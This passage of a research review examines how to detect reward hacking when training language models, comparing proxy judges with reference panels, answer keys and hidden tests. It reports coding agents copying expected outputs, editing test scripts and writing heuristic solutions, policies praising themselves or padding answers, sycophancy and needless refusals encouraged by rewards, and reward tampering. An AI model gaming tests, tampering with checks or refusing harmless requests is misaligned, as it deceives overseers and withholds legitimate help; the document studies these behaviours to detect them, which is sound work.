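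### Two judges throughout training

Yang and colleagues used a single reference judge but checked more often, every 20 steps, and on prompts from outside the training data. In medicine, the reference score fell about three points after its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. In science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600.

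By then the training judge was accepting 89.5% of the science criteria and the reference judge 46.0%. For 43.4% of the criteria, the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected, while the reverse happened for 0.1%. Some of the fall may have come from responses that hit the length limit before they could meet some criteria. But the training judge was given the same unfinished responses and still accepted nearly all the criteria.

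The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the reference score can reflect more kinds of failure than it could in the panel study. A policy that had learned only to satisfy the training rubrics would do badly on the test rubrics even if a perfect judge had trained it. The fall in the reference score can therefore reflect a faulty judge, faulty training rubrics or both. The gap between the two judges' scores suggests a faulty judge, because both judges applied the same test rubric.

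The reference scores also allowed the team to test their remedy, rubric dropout, with a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria left out at every step. All 16 responses to a prompt face the same shortened rubric, because training compares them with one another. The hope is that a trick for satisfying one criterion will stop paying off reliably, while a generally better answer will still score well. This table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600:

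| Policy size | Subject | Full rubric | Half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Almost every figure comes from a single training run, except that the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine twice with half the rubric dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, so the second did no better than training on the full rubric. The difference between those two runs is larger than the gain for the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine. The seven-point gain in science seems more reliable, and a fall of 22 points is very unlikely to be luck.

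A refinement called block dropout has the same problem. It groups criteria that measure nearly the same thing and drops them together, because dropping each of three such criteria with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain came from the second pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, and in the first pair block dropout did 1.1 points worse. This uncertainty comes from training, so only repeated runs can measure it and a better judge can't reduce it.

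### A planted fault

Nobody in either study knew the training judge's weaknesses in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one. Their training reward was an AI judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for itself. They used the score without the bonus as the reference.

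In six of eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus. The proxy score kept climbing while the reference score levelled off or fell, as it had in the studies with real judges. The change began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. In five of the six, the feature became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. Auditing every 20 or 25 steps would give four or five readings in that time, while auditing every 200 steps could miss the whole transition.

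This experiment shows that one exploitable preference is enough to produce the pattern, and that a reference without that preference can reveal it. A real reference judge, however, may share the preference. A policy that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored much lower on a strict instruction-following test than one trained without the bonus (23.7% against 33.3%). On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an AI judge compares responses, it scored slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same habits.

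### How far to trust the panel

The main evidence for the panel is its agreement with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues had medical and science experts mark about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed, and compared the AI judges' verdicts using macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 is

F1 = 2 × agreed cases / (cases the judge gave that verdict + cases the experts gave that verdict)

Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "pass" and F1 for "fail". Suppose experts pass 70 criteria out of 100 and fail 30, and a judge does the same but agrees with them on only 62 of the passes and 22 of the fails. F1 is 0.89 for passes and 0.73 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.81. A judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The published results, multiplied by 100, were:

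| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Whole panel, counting only unanimous rejections as fails | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members' scores, 79.4 to 81.3, are in the range of agreement between human experts. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 81.3 between two experts grading answers about law and finance. Physicians agree less, with a score of 75.6 for pairs of physicians in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench. On the original HealthBench data, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 67.2 between physicians and 69.8 between an AI grader and physicians. These figures suggest that each panel member is about as useful as one more expert, who would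 also disagree with colleagues fairly often. They don't show that the panel is better than a physician, because they depend heavily on the difficulty of the criteria.

The same results are weaker evidence that the panel is better than the judges it audits. The strong training judge did as well as the panel members, and the weak one scored only about three to seven points lower, yet the weak one led to seven times as many exploited criteria. The experts had graded responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had never trained against these judges, so the test contained few of the kinds of responses on which the judges would later disagree most. Fixed benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness.

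Using three judges also helped less than it might seem. The whole panel agreed with the experts no better than Claude Opus 4.6 did alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same thing when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to be wrong about the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

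effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes and would make three worth 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The correlation could differ for frontier models grading medical rubrics, but a unanimous panel of three doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

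Mahmoud and colleagues accept much of this. They call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth, and say they can't rule out faults it shares with the training judges. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both training judges. The unanimity rule limits the damage. If GPT-5.4 shared a training judge's mistake, the other two members could still withhold credit in the reference score, and the exploitation rate would be too low rather than too high. But the rule gives no protection if all three wrongly reject a criterion. The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound, which holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct.

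Requiring unanimity also lowers the reference score. If each judge independently accepted 90% of the criteria that a response really met, all three would accept only 73% of them. Their errors overlap, so the real loss is smaller, but adding a fourth judge would lower the score again without any change in the responses. A developer can therefore learn more from the score's trend during training than from its level, provided the panel and its rules stay the same. Correcting for a change of judge would be hard, because the gap between two judges can change direction from one set of questions to another. The grader in *MeditronFO* scored one model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader did on one part of HealthBench, but higher on the full benchmark and its hardest questions.

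The trend can also mislead if a policy learns to raise the reference judge's scores without improving its responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports some runs in which this happened. Expert labels on responses from late in training would help, especially for criteria that the training judge accepts and the panel rejects, but neither the panel study nor the dropout study collected any. With 400 such labels, the standard error of the panel's measured accuracy would be at most 2.5 percentage points.

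## The case for using only answers that can be checked

A panel of AI judges can make the same mistakes as the judge it audits, and people can share the preferences of a reward model they helped to train. Supporters of checkable answers avoid this problem by testing the reward model on tasks whose results don't depend on anyone's opinion. A maths problem has a known answer, a program passes or fails a test that the policy has never seen, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. If the proxy score rises on such tasks while the share of correct answers stays flat, the judges' shared preferences can't explain the difference.

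### Building a checkable set

The training itself can stay open-ended. The tester sets aside some checkable prompts for the comparison and uses the answer key as the reference.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes one way to build such a set from five public benchmarks, which include mathematics, science questions, programming and instructions that a program can verify. The paper takes up to 500 prompts from each benchmark, samples 32 responses to each prompt and marks them all. It then drops every prompt on which a model's responses were all correct or all incorrect, because no reward model could pick out a better one.

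Dropping those prompts makes sense for testing whether a reward model can choose between responses, but not for tracking a policy through training. If the initial policy always solves a problem and a later checkpoint never does, that is a clear sign of damage, but this filter would remove the problem at both checkpoints.

The method assumes that a policy that exploits the reward model on open-ended prompts will also do so on prompts with checkable answers. This is plausible for some exploits, since a reward model that overrates a confident tone probably does so in physics answers too. It is less plausible for exploits like praising a user's business plan, which has no obvious counterpart in algebra.

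The evidence for transfer is limited. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking learned on one checkable task carried over to other programming tasks, but this doesn't show whether it would carry over to advice or essays. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to game coding tests, and its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. The method needs transfer in the opposite direction, from conversational tasks to checkable ones. The paper's detectors also transferred only weakly to and from code.

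Their measure of sycophancy records whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. A tester who suspects a particular habit can widen a set of checkable questions in a similar way, by looking for questions on which that habit produces a wrong answer.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. The instructions told it to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored the answer:

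proxy score = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature is the number of standard deviations above or below the initial policy's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The researchers also recorded a correctness reward, which did not affect training. It was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response with no proper answer.

The smoothed proxy score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses, while the correctness reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 separate test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

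The correctness reward barely registered this collapse, as the test results show:

| | Right | Wrong | No proper answer | Average correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | +0.10 |
| After training | 7.2% | 3.7% | 89.1% | +0.04 |

An average score near zero reflected guessing at first and unanswered questions later. A tester should therefore plot the shares of correct, incorrect and unanswered questions separately, even when the answer key is perfect.

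Sahoo and Shenk calculated two statistics from the training log. One is a rolling correlation between proxy scores and correctness rewards over the latest 128 responses. They expect a value near 1 from a healthy reward. The final value was −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero because the standard error with 128 responses is about 0.09. But the correlation had hovered near zero throughout the run, so the proxy score was a poor indicator of correctness from the start, and the correlation can't show when the policy began to exploit the proxy.

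The other statistic, the regret gap, compares the changes since the start of training:

regret gap = rise in proxy score − α × rise in correctness reward

Both rewards are smoothed averages. The constant α is the slope of the proxy score against the correctness reward during the first tenth of training, so it converts one scale into the other. If α is 2 and the correctness reward rises by 0.3, the expected rise in the proxy score is 0.6. If the proxy score actually rises by 1.7, the regret gap is 1.1. In the real run, the gap reached values near 2 and ended at 1.097, so about 1.1 points of the proxy's rise had no matching rise in correctness.

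The weak point is α, because the formula assumes that the two rewards move together early in training, and they probably didn't. On a held-out set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 of 476, while the proxy score rose. The set is small, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points, but the larger test confirms the direction. If α came out negative, a later fall in correctness would make the regret gap smaller. Plotting the two reward curves avoids this problem.

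An answer key also can't show why accuracy fell. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and its average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250. Since the answer came last, the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether this happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer, and they suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

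This was a single run with a reward that contained nothing about quality, so it is an easy case. It still shows why the reference must not depend on the features that the proxy rewards. The researchers had also built a score for how lawyerly a response looked, to warn of hacking. That score depended mostly on length, so it rose almost to its maximum and stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

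### Hidden tests, AI judges and human review

Programming seems to offer a stronger check, because a tester can run the code on cases the policy has never seen. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how well this exposes cheating by giving 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running 2025 models.

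Each agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, some of the tests and the script that ran them, so it could copy the expected outputs into its program or edit the tests. The researchers hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. If a program passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one, they treated it as a suspected hack. They also checked for edited test files, asked AI judges to read the code, and reviewed 27 suspicious cases themselves.

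The published percentages give these counts for all three agents:

| Test result | Honest attempt | Clear hack | Heuristic solution or other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 263 | 4 | 8 |
| Passed only the visible tests | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Failed a visible test | 143 | 3 | 27 |

The hidden tests flagged the 14 programs in the middle row. Seven of those were clear hacks, half of the 14 clear hacks in the whole experiment.

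The four honest programs each failed just one hidden test, because they were too slow or didn't handle an unusual case. A hidden test shows that a program doesn't work, but not whether its author tried to cheat.

The hidden tests missed hacks for several reasons. Four hacks passed every test. Three of these were on problems with faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. In the fourth, Gemini edited the test script but submitted a correct program. Another three hacks failed even the visible tests, usually because the agent copied only some of the expected outputs. Claude also wrote three heuristic solutions that passed every test. A typical heuristic solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones, which works if the hidden tests resemble the visible ones.

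AI judges did better. On the 145 problems without faulty tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program from Codex or Claude and missed no known hack, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. This counts against using only answers that can be checked, but those two agents' programs included only 12 known hacks. The researchers also assumed that programs nothing had flagged were honest, so a hack that fooled every judge and passed the tests would not appear in the results. They note that judges have done worse on larger codebases.

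The four honest failures are less of a problem for the comparison between proxy and reference than they seem. The visible tests scored those programs too high, whatever the reason, and the hidden tests corrected the score. But a tester still has to read the code before calling the difference hacking.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Even an answer key needs a program or a model to apply it. A checker that compares text may not recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for such checkers, including these:

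| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on a standard maths set | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on the same set | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Maths reward model, on a set with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They typically accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Language models used as checkers more often accept wrong answers, and some have accepted a response containing only a colon.

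If a checker's error rates stay constant, their effect on measured accuracy is simple:

measured accuracy = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true accuracy

FP is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, and FN is the share of right answers it rejects. A real change of ten points shows up as nine with the first checker in the table and as five with the second, though both would still show the right direction.

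The checker's error rates may change during training, though, because training changes how the policy writes. Suppose true accuracy stays at 80%, but the policy starts giving its answers in words, and a rule-based checker's rejection rate for right answers rises from 10% to 40%. Measured accuracy falls from 72% to 48%, so the policy seems much worse. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the checker's errors on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training.

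A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of common maths checkers, found that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. It attributes 93.0% of one configuration's failures to spaces and punctuation. It adds that published accuracy figures depend on the configuration, which researchers almost never report.

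Software tests can pass wrong solutions and reject correct ones. An attacker found repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company later withdrew this recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and others covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

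Developers can fix many of these faults. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a loose maths checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and stricter matching of numbers to none. For code, checking what the program returned instead of what it printed cut wrong acceptances from 55 in 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest. These zeros apply only to the cases tested, and a policy in training may find other wrong answers that pass.

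### The tasks without an answer key

The main objection is that a good explanation, a tactful letter or sensible advice has no answer key, so the method may measure only the easy part. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide strong evidence for this. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, each time with 5,000 prompts, and tested the results on both kinds of task. Four of the runs were:

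| Training prompts | Source of the reward | Maths problems solved | Coding problems solved | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare responses to open-ended requests, and adjusts for length. Its win rate doubles between the runs, while the maths and coding scores hardly differ. A tester who used only the checkable tasks would have judged these four policies equally good.

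The AI judge could be wrong, and the policies trained on chat might have learned to please it. The maths and coding scores would look the same whether the higher win rates came from better conversation or from flattering the judge, so they couldn't be used to tell which had happened.

Tests can also miss much of what matters in programming. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. About half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted, because they were badly written, broke other code or did not solve the problem. The estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had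 adopted.

### Checking one claim at a time

Supporters of checking can partly answer this objection by pointing out that open-ended responses often contain factual claims. A biography can be written in many ways, for example, but the birth year it gives can be checked. Tools such as VeriScore use a language model to extract the verifiable claims from a response, search the web for each one and decide whether the results support it. Factual precision is the fraction of these claims that are supported.

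Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this kind of check as a training reward, which shows what it leaves out. Their full reward has three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × J

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. J is 1 if an AI judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different combinations and had GPT-4o compare the results with the original model's responses:

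| Parts of the reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding both precision and detail gave the most accurate and detailed responses, but the judge preferred them least. They more often included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

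Such padding raises the precision score. A response with 10 supported claims out of 20 earns 10/21, or 0.48, for precision. Adding 20 true sentences about immigration law raises this to 30/41, or 0.73. The relevance part of the reward stopped the win rate from falling, but it relies on an AI judge, so the reward again depended partly on opinion to cover what the fact-check missed.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found the same padding more widely. They trained one model with five published methods for improving accuracy. Some of the methods produced long answers, and about two-fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. Leaving those claims out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied requests.

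The accuracy check itself makes errors. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that it treats a true claim as false if the search finds no support for it. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed, so a tester should use the same source of evidence for every checkpoint.

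A policy can also raise its precision by saying less. One of the five methods taught the model to answer in a few words. It had the highest precision on biographies but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response. On the more varied requests, most of its answers contained no verifiable claims. Counting those answers as zero gave a precision of 10.1%, and leaving them out gave 78.1%. Advice about whether to leave a job may also contain no verifiable claims, however good or bad it is, so a fact-check would have to score it as zero or ignore it.

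## When does a gap mean reward hacking?

A reference score can come from people, a larger reward model, an AI judge or an answer key. Researchers disagree about what it proves when this score falls behind the proxy score during training. Some infer reward hacking from the two curves, while others label individual responses as hacks. The choice matters because a gap can also come from random errors in the reward model, a bias in the reference, or two evaluators that use different criteria.

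### Noise and selection

Choosing high-scoring responses favours those whose scores were raised by the reward model's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, one of four ways they describe in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. Gao and colleagues' formula for independent, normally distributed errors implies that, if the errors vary as much as quality does, on average only half of a gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. The other half is a gap, even though quality is still rising and no policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

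More optimisation makes this gap wider. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model picks the best of n responses:

| n | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap and the true gain both more than double between n = 10 and n = 1,000, so a widening gap alone is weak evidence of hacking.

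Comparing a later checkpoint's responses with the initial policy's responses that have the same scores can test whether selection alone explains the gap. For a given prompt, best-of-n selects responses only by score, so it doesn't change the average quality of responses with the same score. The same is true of the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the later checkpoint's responses are clearly worse, selection alone can't explain the gap. However, the initial policy may have produced very few responses with scores that high, which makes the comparison difficult.

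Noise of this kind can't reduce quality. Quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or another Goodhart effect was involved.

The effect of selecting for higher scores can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that errors are independent of quality and compare light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed ones, whose extreme values are more common. With sufficiently light tails, choosing ever higher scores raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, average quality eventually returns to where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for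 power-law errors, which can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except for one in a thousand, chosen at random, to which it gives ten extra points. The top-scoring of n responses has an average quality of 1.52 at n = 10 and 2.27 at n = 100, but only 1.37 at n = 1,000. With 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated response will almost certainly score highest, however bad it is.

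Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text that this reward model would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. But it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move the policy 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results make pure noise a less likely explanation for a fall in quality, at least for models like these. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

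Errors that repeat across many responses don't behave like noise, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

### Features that stop tracking quality

The other Goodhart effects involve this kind of repeatable error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Gao and colleagues give an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will write answers far longer than any in that data. They think failures on unfamiliar responses caused most of the decline in their experiments.

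Causal Goodhart can occur even at ordinary lengths. Informative answers tend to be longer, but adding words to an answer doesn't make it more informative. Someone who picks the longest of several answers may well get an informative one, while a policy trained to write longer answers may only learn to pad them. A reward model that rewards length could therefore work well for best-of-n and badly for reinforcement learning.

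Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their experiments, with quality rising less than the score predicts. If they are right, we can't always tell an exploited feature from random error using the curves alone, and someone has to look at the responses.

Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a chosen feature, and their results suggest that a link between the feature and quality helps a policy find the exploit. They measured how strongly each feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio where 1 means no association and a lower value means the feature was more typical of poor responses. Hacking began by step 116 in the three runs with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, but not until step 460 or later in the two with ratios below 0.6. They attribute this to training reinforcing a feature along with the good responses that contain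 it. The feature can therefore spread while the reference score is still rising.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but that later ones might be able to.

### Can a biased reference bend the curve?

Yang and colleagues infer hacking from the directions of the reward-model and reference curves, because a fixed bias in the reference can't make them diverge. This reasoning holds for a fixed bias, but the reference's bias can change as the responses change.

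Suppose the reference deducts 0.1 of a grade for every 100 words. Training raises the real quality of responses from 5.0 to 5.3 but lengthens them from 300 words to 700. The reference score falls from 4.7 to 4.6 because the longer responses lose more marks under the same rule. A reference that added 0.1 per 100 words could hide a real decline in the same way.

Some scorers penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers could end up preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. *Judging the Judges* tested AI judges on 50 pairs in which one response was a longer version of the other with no new facts. A Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter version, with a score of −0.12 where zero means no preference. But when one response had been cut short, it correctly picked the complete one 96% of the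 time, so it seems to have penalised padding rather than length.

Yang and colleagues, whose reference was also a Claude model, acknowledge that their argument fails if the reference's errors change with the policy. They therefore checked the over-credited criteria and the responses themselves, and found evidence of empty templates in both. Another of their results is evidence that the reference wasn't simply marking down the policy's style. In the medical runs, their remedy of leaving out half of each rubric during training raised the share of criteria met from 31.3% to 44.0% for the patient's context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% for communication. If the reference had been reacting only to style, the larger difference would probably have been in communication.

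A fixed difference in strictness between judges can also cause a divergence, because a stricter threshold doesn't lower every pass rate by the same amount. Suppose half of the initial policy's explanations deserve a score of 0.9 and half deserve 0.3, and training replaces them all with explanations that deserve 0.65. Average quality rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The pass rate rises from 50% to 100% under a lenient judge that accepts anything above 0.5, but falls from 50% to zero under a strict judge that requires 0.8. Both judges apply their standards perfectly, but neither pass rate shows that the policy has both become more reliable and stopped producing excellent work.

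Score ceilings cause a related problem, because grades can't record improvement above the maximum. On a scale from 1 to 7, suppose half of the responses already earn a 7 and improve until they would deserve a 9, while the other half decline from 5 to 4. Average quality rises from 6 to 6.5, but the recorded average falls from 6 to 5.5. A ceiling on the proxy instead stops the gap from growing. The training reward in the medical run averaged 98% late in training, so it could hardly rise further whatever the policy learned. Plotting the whole distribution of grades at each checkpoint reveals both problems.

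### Two standards of quality

Sometimes both evaluators describe a response correctly and still disagree about whether it is good. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, provide an example. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, and to refuse if the request was risky. Their simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused:

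| Type of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reward favours refusing ambiguous questions. The study's examples of good answers, however, respond to the question and add a short safety note, and the AI judge that supplies the reference judgements counts an unnecessary refusal as hacking. A policy that refuses an ambiguous question is behaving as the reward's designers intended. Whether that is a fault depends on how cautious the model should be, and a cautious developer could reasonably prefer the refusal.

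When the researchers included ambiguous questions, the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate, as measured by the judge, rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. They attribute such increases to flaws in the reward, but part of this one may come from disagreement over the ambiguous questions.

Refusing a harmless question is different because the reward penalises it too, but the policy can still learn to do it when it can't reliably tell which questions are harmless. If p is the chance that a question is risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. A small penalty for each word further favours short refusals. The reward model and the judge both rate each of these refusals as bad, so comparing their ratings one response at a time would not reveal that the reward had encouraged them.

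### Labelling hacks instead of inferring them

Besides tracking trends in scores, Yao and colleagues use a judge model with 235 billion parameters to label whether each response is reward hacking. The judge receives the image, the question, its risk label, a reference answer and the policy's response. The hacking rate is the share of responses labelled as reward hacking.

The judge's instructions list signs such as ignoring the question, refusing without need and giving a stock refusal. These can also describe a response that is merely bad. The researchers therefore calculate a second rate, using only the prompts on which the training reward scores the new response above one from the model before reinforcement learning:

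restricted rate = hacks among responses the reward prefers to the earlier model's / all responses the reward prefers to the earlier model's

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 responses as hacks. The reward model scores 60 of the 100 higher than the earlier model's responses, and 30 of those 60 are hacks. The hacking rate is 40%, while the restricted rate, which counts only those 60 responses, is 50%, so hacks are more common where the reward model's scores improved. The restriction also removes many failures that the reward model did not reward. For example, if the earlier model answered a harmless question and the new one refuses it, the reward model will normally score the earlier response higher, so the refusal is excluded.

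The restricted rate was the higher of the two in several experiments, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning was creating new failures. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because neither rate takes into account whether the earlier model's response was also a hack. A model that used to give long stock refusals and now gives short ones would earn more reward without learning a new kind of failure. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison, in which the judge graded the old and new responses from 0 to 10. For the smallest model with the simplest reward, the average grade fell by 0.98 as the reward rose.

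*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI judge marks maths answers. Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 problems twice. The researchers count the answers that use a particular loophole and that the judge accepts even though they are wrong according to the answer key. They measure the increase in this count since step 0, so that the judge's original mistakes don't count as hacking.

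Directly labelling responses as hacks can reveal problems that don't show up in an average score. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded their largest model for matching the words of a model answer, its average reference score rose by 0.22 points. But 26.4% of its responses were worse than before, and the judge labelled 11.9% as hacks. These labels all come from one AI judge, and the researchers acknowledge that the rates may reflect its biases.

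In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) benchmarked how well AI judges recognise hacking. They combined eleven public datasets of model behaviour and tested six language models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. Each model read a task and a response, which might include many steps of tool use, and gave a probability that the response was a hack. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

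The kind of hack made a difference. For the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, accuracy was:

| Kind of hack | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Replacing the function that checks the answer with one that always passes | 98–100% |
| Style gaming | Filling a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words | 91–95% |
| Deception | Reading the answer from a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 90–92% |
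| Evaluation gaming | Writing the expected outputs into a program | 79–92% |
| Environment exploitation | Changing a time limit so that a test passes | 54–72% |

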